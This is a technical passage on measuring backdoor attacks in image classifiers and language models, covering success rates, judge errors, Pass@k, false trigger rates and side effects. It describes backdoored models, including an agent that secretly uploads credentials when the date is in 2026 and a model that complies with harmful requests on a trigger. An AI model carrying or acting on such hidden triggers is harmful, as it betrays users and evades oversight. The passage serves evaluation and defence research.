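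The 95% and 46% figures come from different layers. Exact matching gave its lowest ASR at layer 20, but good answers were most common at layer 11, which had about ten times as many of them as layer 20 and fewer than half as many refusals. If 30.47% is the peak, layer 20 produced only about 3% good answers, and its behavioural rate was still about 95%. Exact matching therefore showed a 95% removal at layer 20 when the actual removal was about 5%. Tuning a defence against an exact string risks choosing the setting that best rewords the refusal.

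The behavioural rate has flaws too. It counts any damage from the removal technique as success for the attack, so if the technique reduced the model to nonsense, the rate would be 100% even though the backdoor was gone. It also misses cases where the trigger replaces an answer that would have been wrong anyway, as the researcher acknowledges. The rate measures recovery, which is close to robust accuracy for classifiers, and is most informative when reported alongside the share of refusals.

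The evidence comes from one author, two small models and one backdoor. Sampling error alone puts the 46% figure anywhere between roughly 38% and 57%, if the two groups of answers are treated as independent. A fixed refusal may also be close to the worst case for exact matching, because chat models use many stock refusals. A backdoor that inserts a particular web address would leave less room for paraphrase. "Sorry. I can not help with that." is clearly still a refusal, but the size of the gap may not carry over to other attacks.

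### What a judge model gets wrong

A judge model can recognise paraphrases, but the ASR then depends on the judge and its instructions. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to decide whether a model had complied with a harmful request. They point out that harmfulness scores can depend on a model's general ability. A more capable model may write a more useful harmful answer and so score higher, even if its backdoor is no stronger.

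Judge errors matter most when the attack rarely works. Let f be the share of failures that the judge mistakes for successes and m the share of successes that it misses. Then

measured ASR = true ASR × (1 − m) + (1 − true ASR) × f

If the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates are both 5%, a true ASR of 90% appears as 86%, but a true ASR of 2% appears as 6.8%. Most of the apparent successes in the second case are the judge's mistakes. Testers can roughly estimate the false-positive rate, f, by running the judge on a clean control model's answers to the same prompts and measuring the share it marks as successes.

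### Perplexity as a success test

Some backdoors have no target wording at all. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after the trigger, and scored the attack by perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The text consists of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns each token a probability p given the tokens before it:

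perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 have a perplexity of 2.8, as if each token had been drawn from about three equally likely options. If every token had a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000.

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and calculated how much the trigger raised the average perplexity. They counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack. They call this threshold qualitative, meaning that text beyond it is noticeably degraded. The exact threshold would matter for a weaker attack, but it made little difference to their main result because the rise exceeded 200 in every model they counted as backdoored at the end of training.

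An average rise in perplexity doesn't show how many outputs an attack changed, so it can't be read as an attack success rate (ASR). An average rise of 200 could mean that the perplexity of every output rose by 200, or that one in ten rose by 2,000 and the rest didn't change. The ASR would be 100% in the first case and perhaps 10% in the second. Perplexity can also be misleading for a single output. Text that repeats one word over and over is useless but has a low perplexity. A sensible passage can have a high perplexity if it contains many rare names. Models also assign different probabilities to the same text, so a rise of 50 in one paper need not be equivalent to a rise of 50 in another.

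Souly and colleagues chose gibberish output because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training. Compliance with harmful requests would not work as a test at that stage. A model without safety training continues harmful text whether or not it has a backdoor, so a clean control model would also be scored as a success.

### Success in at least one of several attempts

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give a harmful output once and a harmless one the next time. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of prompts on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

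Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that succeeds on 2% of attempts (p = 2%) has a success rate of about 48% when scored by Pass@32, because the chance that all 32 attempts fail is 0.98³², or about 52%.

Hu and colleagues report both measures for the same outputs. The attacker's trigger was either a rare string or an ordinary file path containing a company's name. The table gives averages over three training runs for the finished agents, and the last column gives the value predicted from Pass@1 using the formula.

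| Model size and trigger | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@32 if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary path | 50.9% | 92.7% | nearly 100% |
| 1.7 billion, ordinary path | 10.9% | 51.9% | 98% |
| 0.6 billion, ordinary path | 0.7% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 1.8% | 10.5% | 44% |

The measured Pass@32 is always below the prediction because successes cluster on certain prompts. For the rare string, about nine in ten prompts never produced the command in 32 attempts. On the other prompts, it appeared in about 17% of attempts (1.8 divided by 10.5).

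The two measures can also rank attacks differently. The last row of the table has a higher Pass@1 than the row above it but a lower Pass@32. This reversal may be due to chance, because results varied so much between training runs. Pass@32 for the smallest model ranged from 0.5% to 30.6%.

Hu and colleagues defend Pass@32 by arguing that an agent in use will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a good reason to consider repeated attempts, but their 32 attempts all use the same prompt, while different users would send different prompts. For a model with a 1.8% average success rate per attempt, the attacker would have about a 10.5% chance of at least one success from 32 attempts at one randomly chosen prompt, and about a 44% chance from one attempt at each of 32 randomly chosen prompts.

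A baseline needs to allow the same number of attempts as the score it is compared with. Hu and colleagues found the malicious command in at most 0.06% of outputs when the trigger was absent, but this is a rate per attempt. Over 32 independent attempts, the chance of the command appearing at least once could reach 1.9%, which is the fairer figure to compare with a Pass@32 score.

A test with no successes is also less reassuring when an attack can be tried repeatedly. If an attack fails on all 256 test prompts, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is still 1.5%. At that rate, at least one of 32 independent attempts would succeed about 38% of the time.

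### Why the scores of different studies don't compare

Language switching has one of the clearest success tests. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues made a model switch from English to German after the trigger, and defined ASR as the share of triggered outputs in which it did so. They argue that this test is objective and largely independent of the model's ability. A program that identifies languages can check the outputs. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies a backdoor that switches a model to French, refers to one such program, fastText. Evaluators still need a rule for very short answers, computer code and answers that change language halfway.

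Biased sentiment is harder to score because it comes in degrees. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made a model speak well or badly of a topic such as abortion or Joe Biden. They had GPT-5-nano rate the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, then divided the rating by 10. The model without a backdoor averaged 0.13, and the strongest negative attack raised this to 0.61. They describe the result as a percentage, but it is an average rating, not the share of answers that were hostile. A score of 0.5 could come from answers that are all moderately negative, or from an even mix of glowing and vicious ones.

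The scale also has little room to show positive bias, because it measures negativity. If a neutral answer already gets a rating near zero, an enthusiastic one can hardly score lower. The best positive attack lowered the score from 0.13 to 0.10, and Das and colleagues conclude that positive backdoors are harder to train. They may be right, but this scale is a poor way to test that.

For wrong reasoning, *MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a success only when the model's final answer matches the one the attacker chose.

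| Target behaviour | Study | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Souly and colleagues | Rise in average perplexity, with success above 50 |
| Switching language | Souly and colleagues | Share of outputs that change to German |
| Harmful compliance | Souly and colleagues | Share of outputs that a judge model calls compliant |
| Harmful compliance | Makhlouf and colleagues | Share of outputs that are not refusals |
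| Biased sentiment | Das and colleagues | Average negativity rating from 0 to 1 |
| Wrong reasoning | Zeng and colleagues | Share of final answers that equal the attacker's choice |
| Running a command | Hu and colleagues | Share of prompts with a match in at least one of 32 attempts |

A score of 0.9 would mean something different in almost every row. Even the two rows on harmful compliance differ, because an incoherent reply counts as a success under one rule and probably as a failure under the other.

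Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which attack is stronger or which system is safer rest on comparisons of this kind. Their main example is jailbreaking, where an attacker uses prompts alone to get around a model's safety training, but the argument applies equally to backdoors. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that their argument is qualitative and doesn't measure how much evidence a flawed comparison loses. For backdoors, the replication on Llama gives one such figure. Changing only the success test raised the ASR from about 65% to 99% on the same 256 answers. If researchers publish their models' outputs along with the scores, others can make the same check and apply one success test to several attacks.

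## Activation without the exact trigger

The attack success rate (ASR) is measured on inputs with the exact trigger, and clean accuracy is measured on ordinary test inputs. A deployed model also receives inputs of neither kind. A user may happen to write half of a trigger sentence, or image compression may fade a trigger before it reaches the model. The table separates these cases, using the white square as the trigger.

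| Input | Example | Who produces it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | A photograph with nothing unusual in the corner | Any user | False trigger rate |
| Near trigger (a fragment or look-alike) | A photograph with a white date stamp in the corner | Any user, by chance | False trigger rate or near-trigger accuracy |
| Altered trigger | The attacker's own square, fainter or in another place | The attacker | ASR for each alteration |

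The two new measures are

False trigger rate = (inputs without the true trigger on which the backdoor fires) ÷ (all tested inputs without the true trigger)

Near-trigger accuracy = (inputs with a near trigger on which the backdoor stays silent) ÷ (all tested inputs with a near trigger)

The two rates add up to 100% when measured on the same set of near-trigger inputs. The false trigger rate on ordinary inputs is a separate measure and is usually much lower than the rate on near triggers, so a paper has to specify which inputs it tested.

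### Why clean accuracy misses accidental activations

Suppose a backdoored classifier wrongly gives the target label to one ordinary image in a thousand. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that adds ten errors, or 0.1 percentage points, to the roughly 600 that a clean model would make. Accuracy can differ by more than that between two training runs of the same network.

Activation on near triggers has little or no effect on clean accuracy because the test set contains few or none of them. For example, a backdoor could fire on every photograph with a date stamp without lowering clean accuracy if no test image has one.

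Clean accuracy can be a more useful measure when the model generates text. For their language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues defined it as the share of responses to trigger-free prompts in which the model does not change language. This is 100% minus the false trigger rate on ordinary prompts, so it counts accidental activations, although a small test will still miss rare ones.

### Fragments of a trigger sentence

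Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced the measure as the "false triggered rate" in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, while studying attacks that use a whole sentence as the trigger. Such a sentence looks more natural than a stray "cf", and ordinary users are unlikely to write it exactly, but they may well write part of it.

For a piece of text S that is not the true trigger, the rate is

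FTR(S) = (test inputs outside the target class that receive the target label once S is inserted) ÷ (test inputs outside the target class)

This rate uses the ASR formula, with a wrong trigger in place of the right one. Ideally, a tester would use inputs that already contain S, but a test set may have only a handful of them, and each fragment would be tested on different inputs. Yang and colleagues therefore inserted every fragment into all the test inputs outside the target class. They scored a whole trigger sentence by averaging the rates for five plausible fragments.

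Yang and colleagues' main example is BERT trained on film reviews from IMDB, with the trigger "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". The table gives the share of reviews that received the target label. The last column shows their own attack, which is meant to activate only when the words "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" all appear.

| Inserted text | Clean model | Sentence backdoor | Three-word backdoor |
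|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trigger sentence | 6.21% | 95.97% | 95.66% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90% | 94.41% | 10.60% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70% | 92.65% | 6.31% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77% | 39.59% | 7.44% |

Two of the fragments worked almost as well as the full sentence. This did not show up in the usual scores, since the model with the sentence backdoor had a clean accuracy of 93.41%, compared with 93.46% for the clean model, a difference of about a dozen reviews in a test set of 25,000.

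On IMDB, the sentence backdoor's average over five fragments was 63.85%. On four other datasets of product reviews, restaurant reviews and online comments, it ranged from 55.23% to 99.23%. The average depends on which fragments the tester picks. On IMDB it was 75.55% with three fragments, 66.01% with seven and 64.43% with nine. Yang and colleagues conclude that five fragments are enough for a reliable average, but the individual rates range from 12.31% to 94.41%, and the average gives common and rare phrases equal weight.

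The separate rates are more informative. On Amazon product reviews, the full trigger, "I have bought it from a store with my friends last weekend", had an ASR of 99.50%. The shorter "I have bought it last weekend" had a slightly higher ASR of 99.89%, while "I have bought it from a store" had an ASR of 24.80%. The model had in effect learned to react to "last weekend" rather than to the full twelve-word sentence.

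Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention scores, which show how much weight each word gets when BERT forms its answer. In the backdoored model, nearly all of the weight fell on the trigger sentence, and a fragment of it still received a large share. They suggest that the backdoor activates once enough of the trigger's words are present. The pattern fits the results, but attention scores alone don't prove what caused an answer.

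### What the false trigger rate leaves out

The three-word backdoor's false trigger rate averaged 8.35% over the five fragments, but much of that is ordinary error. On the three fragments in the table it averaged 8.1%, while the clean model gave the target label to 6.5% of the reviews. A false trigger rate should therefore be compared with the rate for a clean control model, just as an ASR should.

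The low figure is also only partly reassuring, because each of the five fragments lacks at least one of the three trigger words. When Yang and colleagues inserted "I and my friends went to the cinema at weekend", the backdoor fired on 95.80% of the reviews. They report this as a strength, since the attacker can vary the wording. But an innocent reviewer could easily mention friends, a cinema and a weekend, and the false trigger rate would exclude any resulting activation because the review contains the true trigger. Defining the trigger more broadly can therefore lower the score without preventing any accidental activations.

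These percentages apply only to inputs that contain the fragment. Suppose that a million reviews outside the target class include 100 with the words "I have watched this movie with my friends". The backdoored model would give the target label to about 94 of those 100, and the clean model to about 7. Across the million reviews, clean accuracy would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points. To estimate how often a backdoor fires by accident in use, a tester has to multiply each fragment's rate by the fragment's frequency, which Yang and colleagues did not measure.

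### Wrong triggers in larger language models

Souly and colleagues tested their backdoors with phrases that resembled the trigger, a string of three Latin-sounding words. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They give exact scores for one model, trained on 1,000 samples of which 100 were poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, meaning it still complied with about 7% of harmful requests when they contained a similar phrase instead of the trigger.

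They describe this model as having fully learned the backdoor, which is fair for an attacker who cares mainly about the 96%, but the 7% shows that the backdoor responds to more than the exact phrase. The 93% is higher than the 36% implied by Yang and colleagues' IMDB average (100% minus 63.85%), but that does not establish that the newer backdoor is more precise. Yang and colleagues used a harder test, because a fragment made of the trigger's own words is closer to the trigger than a different phrase that looks similar. Near-trigger accuracy is hard to interpret unless the paper lists the near triggers.

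Near-trigger accuracy also depends on when it is measured. In the language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high when they mixed poisoned and clean text. When they used batches of only poisoned text, it dropped somewhat, though clean accuracy did not change. Further training on clean text quickly returned near-trigger accuracy to nearly 100%.

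The backdoor seems to have become more selective. Fading would also raise near-trigger accuracy, which is 100% in a model that has lost its backdoor, but it is probably not the whole explanation here because ASR declined only slowly over the same period. Clean training did not have this effect in every setting. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their sentence-backdoored models on clean data, the average false trigger rates were still between 49% and 88%.

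Souly and colleagues report near-trigger tests for the language-switching and harmful-compliance backdoors, but not for the gibberish backdoor in the models they trained from scratch, so it is still unknown how selective that backdoor is.

### Small rates and large numbers of queries

Suppose a model receives a million queries, ten of which contain the trigger, and the backdoor activates on all ten. If the false trigger rate is 0.1%, the backdoor also activates on about 1,000 of the other 999,990 queries. The attacker intended only about one in a hundred of these activations.

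| False trigger rate | Unintended activations per million queries | Intended share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% |

In general, if a share π of the queries carries the trigger, the ASR is A and the false trigger rate is f, then

intended share = πA ÷ (πA + (1 − π)f)

When π is very small, the result depends almost entirely on whether f is even smaller. Hu and colleagues found an upper limit of 0.06% on f for their malicious command. At that rate, a million outputs without the trigger could include 600 unintended commands.

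Ordinary tests are too small to measure such rates. If a backdoor fired by mistake on 1% of prompts, a test of 300 prompts, as many as Souly and colleagues used for gibberish, would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of showing no activations. Zero activations in 300 prompts therefore only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%, which allows up to about 10,000 unintended activations per million queries.

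After n tests without an activation, the upper limit on the rate of mistaken activations is about 3/n. Showing that a backdoor fires by mistake on fewer than ten queries in a million would therefore take about 300,000 tests with no activations. The test inputs would also have to resemble real traffic, because prompts from a single source may never contain phrases that users elsewhere write every day.

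### When the trigger itself changes

A trigger may reach the model in a different form from the one in the training data. Software resizes and compresses images, and a physical trigger also looks different as lighting and distance change. The natural score for such cases is a grid of attack success rates, with one row for each form of the trigger in training and one column for each form in testing.

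Wu and colleagues built grids of this kind for three attacks in BackdoorBench. They placed the BadNets patch in the middle of the image or in one of the four corners, varied the blend ratio of Blended from 0.01 to 0.4, and varied the strength of SIG, an attack that adds a wave pattern to the image. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to a patch in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. This did not happen on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result may be due to training programs often mirroring images at random, which would move a patch from one top corner to the other.

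For Blended and SIG, stronger test triggers generally worked better, and networks that had successfully learned from a weak trigger were least affected by changes in strength. All three attacks tolerated more variation at higher poisoning rates. Results differed so much between datasets, networks and poisoning rates that a single grid provides little evidence about an attack in general.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied trigger strength in more detail in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, using seven attacks on four image datasets. The table shows some of their results for a square patch on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned. An opacity of 1.0 means a solid patch, and lower values let more of the image show through.

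| Opacity in training | ASR at test opacity 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.29% | 16.88% | 21.55% | 23.86% | 25.89% |
| 0.3 | 88.95% | 98.72% | 99.98% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 9.90% | 10.25% | 46.49% | 97.01% | 99.98% |

The network in the last row has an ASR of 99.98% when tested conventionally, with the same trigger as in training. When the test trigger has half the opacity, the backdoor works less than half of the time, and at an opacity of 0.3 it doesn't work at all. (An ASR near 10% means no effect here, assuming that target-class images were counted.) The network trained at 0.3 has a slightly lower ASR with its own training trigger, 98.72%, but fading the trigger affects it far less. At 0.2, the training trigger was too faint for the network to learn properly.

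A stronger trigger at test time does not always raise ASR. Lin and colleagues trained a network on photographs of faces, using an eight-pixel-wide picture of a bomb as the patch. ASR was 99.79% with a test patch of that width but 34.11% with one 24 pixels wide. They attribute failures of this kind to the small overlap between patches of different sizes, so a larger patch may in effect be a different trigger.

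One summary of a row in such a grid is its worst case, the lowest ASR over all the test opacities. Lin and colleagues compared networks trained on one opacity with networks trained on a mixture of two, poisoning 10% of the training set in both cases. The best single-opacity attack had a worst-case ASR of 10.61%, which amounts to complete failure, and the best mixture reached 92.77%. In their abstract they attribute the 92.77% to a mixture of opacities 1.0 and 0.1, but their results table lists it for 0.7 and 0.1 and gives 66.98% for 1.0 and 0.1.

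The size of the jump also depends on which opacities are tested. In the grid above, the network trained on opacity 0.3 alone had an ASR of at least 88.95% at every test opacity from 0.2 to 1.0. The best single opacity in the comparison had a worst case of 10.61%, so the test probably included an even fainter trigger, at which every single-opacity attack failed. The averages were much closer, at 84.67% and 99.08%. A worst-case ASR is therefore meaningful only if the weakest trigger tested is also reported.

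### When broad activation helps the attacker

A backdoor that still works when its trigger is faded or compressed helps an attacker who can't control what happens to an image on its way to the model, but the attacker is worse off if the backdoor also activates on other people's inputs. Both effects come from the model's tendency to treat similar inputs alike, and a high ASR on faint triggers doesn't show how far that tendency extends. A network that reacts to a square at an opacity of 0.1 might also react to a pale patch of sky in the corner of a photograph. Lin and colleagues scored their attacks mainly by ASR and clean accuracy, which can't show whether this happens. A test with natural look-alikes of the trigger could, much as Chen and colleagues tested their face-recognition network with the wrong pair of glasses.

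How easily an accidental activation exposes a backdoor depends on the target behaviour. Yang and colleagues argue that users will expose a backdoor when the model misclassifies their reviews. That seems optimistic for a single review, because their clean model also gets about 7% of reviews wrong, so one error doesn't reveal a backdoor. A pattern would be easier to spot. A site's staff might notice, for instance, that complaints kept coming from people who had mentioned last weekend. An assistant that suddenly answers in German, or an agent that downloads a program nobody asked for, would attract attention after far fewer activations.

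If an attacker wants to make a model unreliable, or to run a malicious program on as many computers as possible, an accidental activation by an unsuspecting user is as useful as an intended one, at least until someone investigates. A false trigger rate of 0.1% could add to the damage from such an attack, but it could ruin one that depends on staying secret for years. A backdoor that activates broadly may also have other triggers that still work after a defender has removed the known one.

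## Side effects on the model's normal behaviour

A backdoor can change what a model does on inputs that contain nothing like the trigger, because the same weights process every input. Clean accuracy detects only some of these changes. It is an average over the whole test set, so it can hide damage to a small group of inputs. It also misses any change that does not alter the predicted labels.

### How an average hides damage to one class

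Suppose a clean control model correctly labels 94% of the images in each CIFAR-10 class. A backdoored model does equally well on nine classes but correctly labels only 84% of the birds. The backdoored model's clean accuracy is (9 × 94% + 84%) ÷ 10, or 93%, so the ten-point loss on birds lowers the average by one point.

In a 2023 paper, Abad and colleagues compared the average accuracy of clean and poisoned networks and found a loss of less than one percentage point in almost all cases. The exception was Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where the loss was about two points. A loss of that size could mean that accuracy fell slightly in every class, or that the network could no longer recognise about seven classes at all. The figure of seven assumes that the clean network recognised 58% of the images in each class, roughly the accuracy that Wu and colleagues measured for a clean ResNet18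 on this dataset.

Per-class measures separate these cases:

Class accuracy = (test inputs of class c with F(x) = c) ÷ (test inputs of class c)

Target-class accuracy = class accuracy for the target label t

Target-class precision = (test inputs of class t with F(x) = t) ÷ (all test inputs with F(x) = t)

Target-class accuracy falls if the network relies on the trigger and learns less about the class itself. The risk is greatest for clean-label attacks, which mark only images of the target class. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, studied such an attack on networks that learn mostly from unlabelled images and assign the labels themselves. Once the network labels a marked image correctly, further training ties the label to the mark instead of the object. The attack worked with 0.2% of the training data marked. On CIFAR-10 that is about 100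 images, or 2% of one class, so the network still has many unmarked images of that class to learn from. Turner and colleagues' simple clean-label attack marked a quarter of the class, so it could reduce target-class accuracy more.

When a backdoor fires by mistake, the model assigns images from other classes to the target class, which lowers that class's precision. *DeepPayload* (2021) describes an attack that adds a trigger detector to a finished network. The attack lowered the accuracy of five networks by 0.9 to 1.4 points, which the paper attributes to the detector mistaking ordinary inputs for triggered ones. The paper calls this loss minimal because the original networks' accuracies ranged from 63.7% to 75.8%. But that range reflects differences between networks, and a user of any one of them would still lose about a point.

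The table adds a third model to the CIFAR-10 example, one whose backdoor fires on 1% of ordinary images of other classes.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Target-class accuracy | Target-class precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control model | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Recognises fewer birds | 93% | 84% | 93% |
| Backdoor fires by mistake | 93% | 94% | 86% |

The two damaged models have the same clean accuracy, and each looks nearly normal on one of the other two measures.

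Researchers have long been able to measure accuracy for each class. In 2017, Gu and colleagues reported the error on each digit for both a clean and a backdoored network. BackdoorBench can produce a confusion matrix, which counts how often inputs from each class receive each label, although its main scores are averages. Shejwalkar and colleagues define a stealthy attack as one that leaves ordinary inputs from every class correctly labelled, which a high average accuracy cannot establish.

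Per-class scores are noisier than averages. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a class accuracy of 94% has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 points either way. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, so at an accuracy of 71% the interval is about 9 points either way. The largest drop among 100 classes will look alarmingly big even without an attack. A tester can find out how large a drop to expect by comparing two clean models trained with different seeds.

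### Adversarial examples and confidence

A network can keep its accuracy and still become easier to fool. Researchers usually measure this with adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly to cause an error. Papers on adversarial attacks often call this "robust accuracy", but that term has a different meaning in backdoor research.

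*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that a backdoored network represents adversarial examples much as it represents triggered images. Someone searching for a small change to an image that fools the network might therefore activate the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

Adversarial accuracy is poorly suited to detecting this in an ordinary network. In the same paper, a normally trained network labelled 98.67% of ordinary images correctly but only 3.64% of adversarially altered ones, so a backdoor could lower its adversarial accuracy by at most 3.64 points. A more sensitive test would measure how small an alteration can be and still change the label, or how often such alterations lead to the target label, and compare the result with that of a clean control model. A backdoor could cause a larger drop in networks trained to resist adversarial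 examples, which had adversarial accuracies of up to about 80% in that paper. For these networks, the literature has mostly studied how such training affects vulnerability to backdoors, rather than how a backdoor affects resistance to adversarial examples. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several studies in which hardening a model against some adversarial attacks may have made it more vulnerable to backdoors.

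Confidence can also change while the labels stay the same. A model is well calibrated if its predictions are right about 80% of the time when it assigns them a probability of 80%. To measure this, a tester sorts the N predictions into groups by confidence and calculates

expected calibration error = Σ (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

where n is the number of predictions in a group. A model that is 94% accurate and always 99% confident has an error of 5 points. One that is equally accurate and always 94% confident has an error of zero, and clean accuracy cannot tell them apart.

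*Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes a backdoor attack designed to cause bad calibration. When the trigger is present, a language model spreads its probability almost evenly over the possible answers to a multiple-choice question but keeps its original answer slightly ahead. A test that checked only the chosen answer would therefore miss the attack. The attack is meant to leave prompts without the trigger unaffected, so it provides no evidence of a side effect. Few studies appear to have tested whether other backdoors disturb calibration on ordinary inputs, although testers who have saved the model's probabilities can calculate calibration error without running the model again.

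### The sharpness of the loss surface

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how well they withstand small changes to their weights. Training brings the weights to a low point of the loss, and the loss may rise gently or steeply around it. The Hessian H, a matrix of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes this curvature. At a low point, changing the weights by a small vector δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. If λmax is the largest eigenvalue of H, a change of length r raises it by at most about

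½ × λmax × r²

With λmax = 10 and r = 0.1, the loss would rise by 0.05, lowering the probability of a correct label from 95% to about 90%. With λmax = 176.2 and the same r, the loss would rise by 0.88 and the probability would fall to about 39%.

The second value comes from BackdoorBench, in which Wu and colleagues estimated the Hessian for CIFAR-10 networks backdoored at a 10% poisoning rate. They used 1,024 randomly chosen images and ran the calculation separately on clean and poisoned images. On clean images, most of the networks were at fairly flat points of the loss. The exception was the network attacked with WaNet, which uses a slight warping of the whole image as its trigger. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue, λmax, was 176.2. Wu and colleagues infer that a backdoor can also affect how a network learns clean images.

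The inference is plausible, but the comparison is between backdoored networks. Measuring how much sharpness the backdoor added would require a clean control model. In WaNet the attacker also controls the training, so the training procedure may be responsible. The measure also has a weakness, because if a normalisation step follows a layer, doubling that layer's weights divides its curvature by four but leaves the network's outputs essentially unchanged. Wu and colleagues call for more work on measuring sharpness and on how it relates to performance.

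### Separating the implant from the fine-tuning

Attackers usually plant a backdoor in a language model by fine-tuning a finished model, and fine-tuning changes a model even when the data are harmless. The clean control model therefore has to be a fine-tuned copy too, not the original model. The total change then splits into two parts:

poisoned − original = (control − original) + (poisoned − control)

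The first part is the effect of fine-tuning, and the second is the effect of the implant.

Das and colleagues had no such control in their study of biased sentiment. They tested their backdoored models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The original Llama-2-7b-chat scored 0.46, and the backdoored models were generally within 0.05 of that. Das and colleagues conclude that the attacks largely preserve the model's usefulness. However, each question has four options, so guessing would score 0.25, and a loss of 0.05 would remove almost a quarter of the original model's margin over guessing. The cause of the losses is also unclear. The attack that best preserved the score used training answers written by GPT-4, while the others used Llama's own answers, so the quality of the text may have mattered as much as the backdoor.

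Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, did include the control. They put a backdoor in an agent that runs commands for software engineers. When the system date is in 2026, the agent runs the requested command and a second one that uploads the user's credentials. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters, on 3,181 ordinary conversations and 3,181 poisoned copies. They fine-tuned the control models on only the ordinary conversations.

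On requests without the trigger, the original 8-billion-parameter model issued the intended command 60.4% of the time, the control model 87.5% and the backdoored model 89.3%. The backdoored model scored 29 points higher than the original but only 1.8 points higher than the control, and a 1.8-point difference could be due to chance in a test of 1,000 requests.

Pallakonda and colleagues also ran 18 general benchmarks. The table shows some of the scores. The implant's effect is the poisoned model's score minus the control's.

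| Model and benchmark | Original | Control | Poisoned | Effect of implant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, average of 18 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 | −0.6 |
| 8 billion, TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion, XSTest (needless refusals) | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 | +2.4 |
| 8 billion, BBQ (social bias) | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 | −7.7 |
| 8 billion, HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 74.3 | 74.2 | 69.5 | −4.7 |
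| 4 billion, average of 18 | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5 | +0.6 |
| 4 billion, HellaSwag | 65.6 | 67.3 | 56.6 | −10.7 |
| 4 billion, MMLU | 69.7 | 68.0 | 61.7 | −6.3 |
| 4 billion, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 34.3 | 11.1 | 30.0 | +18.9 |

On TruthfulQA, the backdoored model scored 11.4 points below the original, but the control's score fell just as much. Without the control, the drop would have looked like an effect of the backdoor.

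Pallakonda and colleagues' claim that the attack leaves no trace on standard benchmarks is true of the average scores but too strong for the individual ones. HellaSwag scores fell at both model sizes, and on the smaller model large losses and gains cancelled out in the average. The researchers say they cannot separate the gap on BBQ from chance because they trained only one control model per size. The same caution applies to the 18.9-point gain in programming, which probably reflects an unusually poor control model more than any benefit from the backdoor.

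The control also received less training. Both models went through their data twice, but the poisoned set was twice as large, so the backdoored model trained for about 400 steps and the control for about 200. Some of the apparent effect of the implant could come from the extra steps. A better comparison would build the control set by replacing each poisoned conversation with a second copy of the ordinary one, and would repeat both runs with several seeds.

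A strict format check can make the side effects of fine-tuning look larger than they are. When Pallakonda and colleagues required answers in a fixed format, scores on several benchmarks fell by 5 to 40 points after fine-tuning. The scores were stable when a judge model assessed the content of the answers instead. Fine-tuning had changed how the models wrote their answers more than what they could do.

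### Benign examples keep the backdoor conditional

The ordinary conversations in the poisoned training set also help to hide the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned examples and ordinary conversations separately, and counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR was at least 90%. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the ordinary conversations, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when the poisoned examples were in the majority.

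| Benign examples | Installed backdoors | Median false trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 0.3% |

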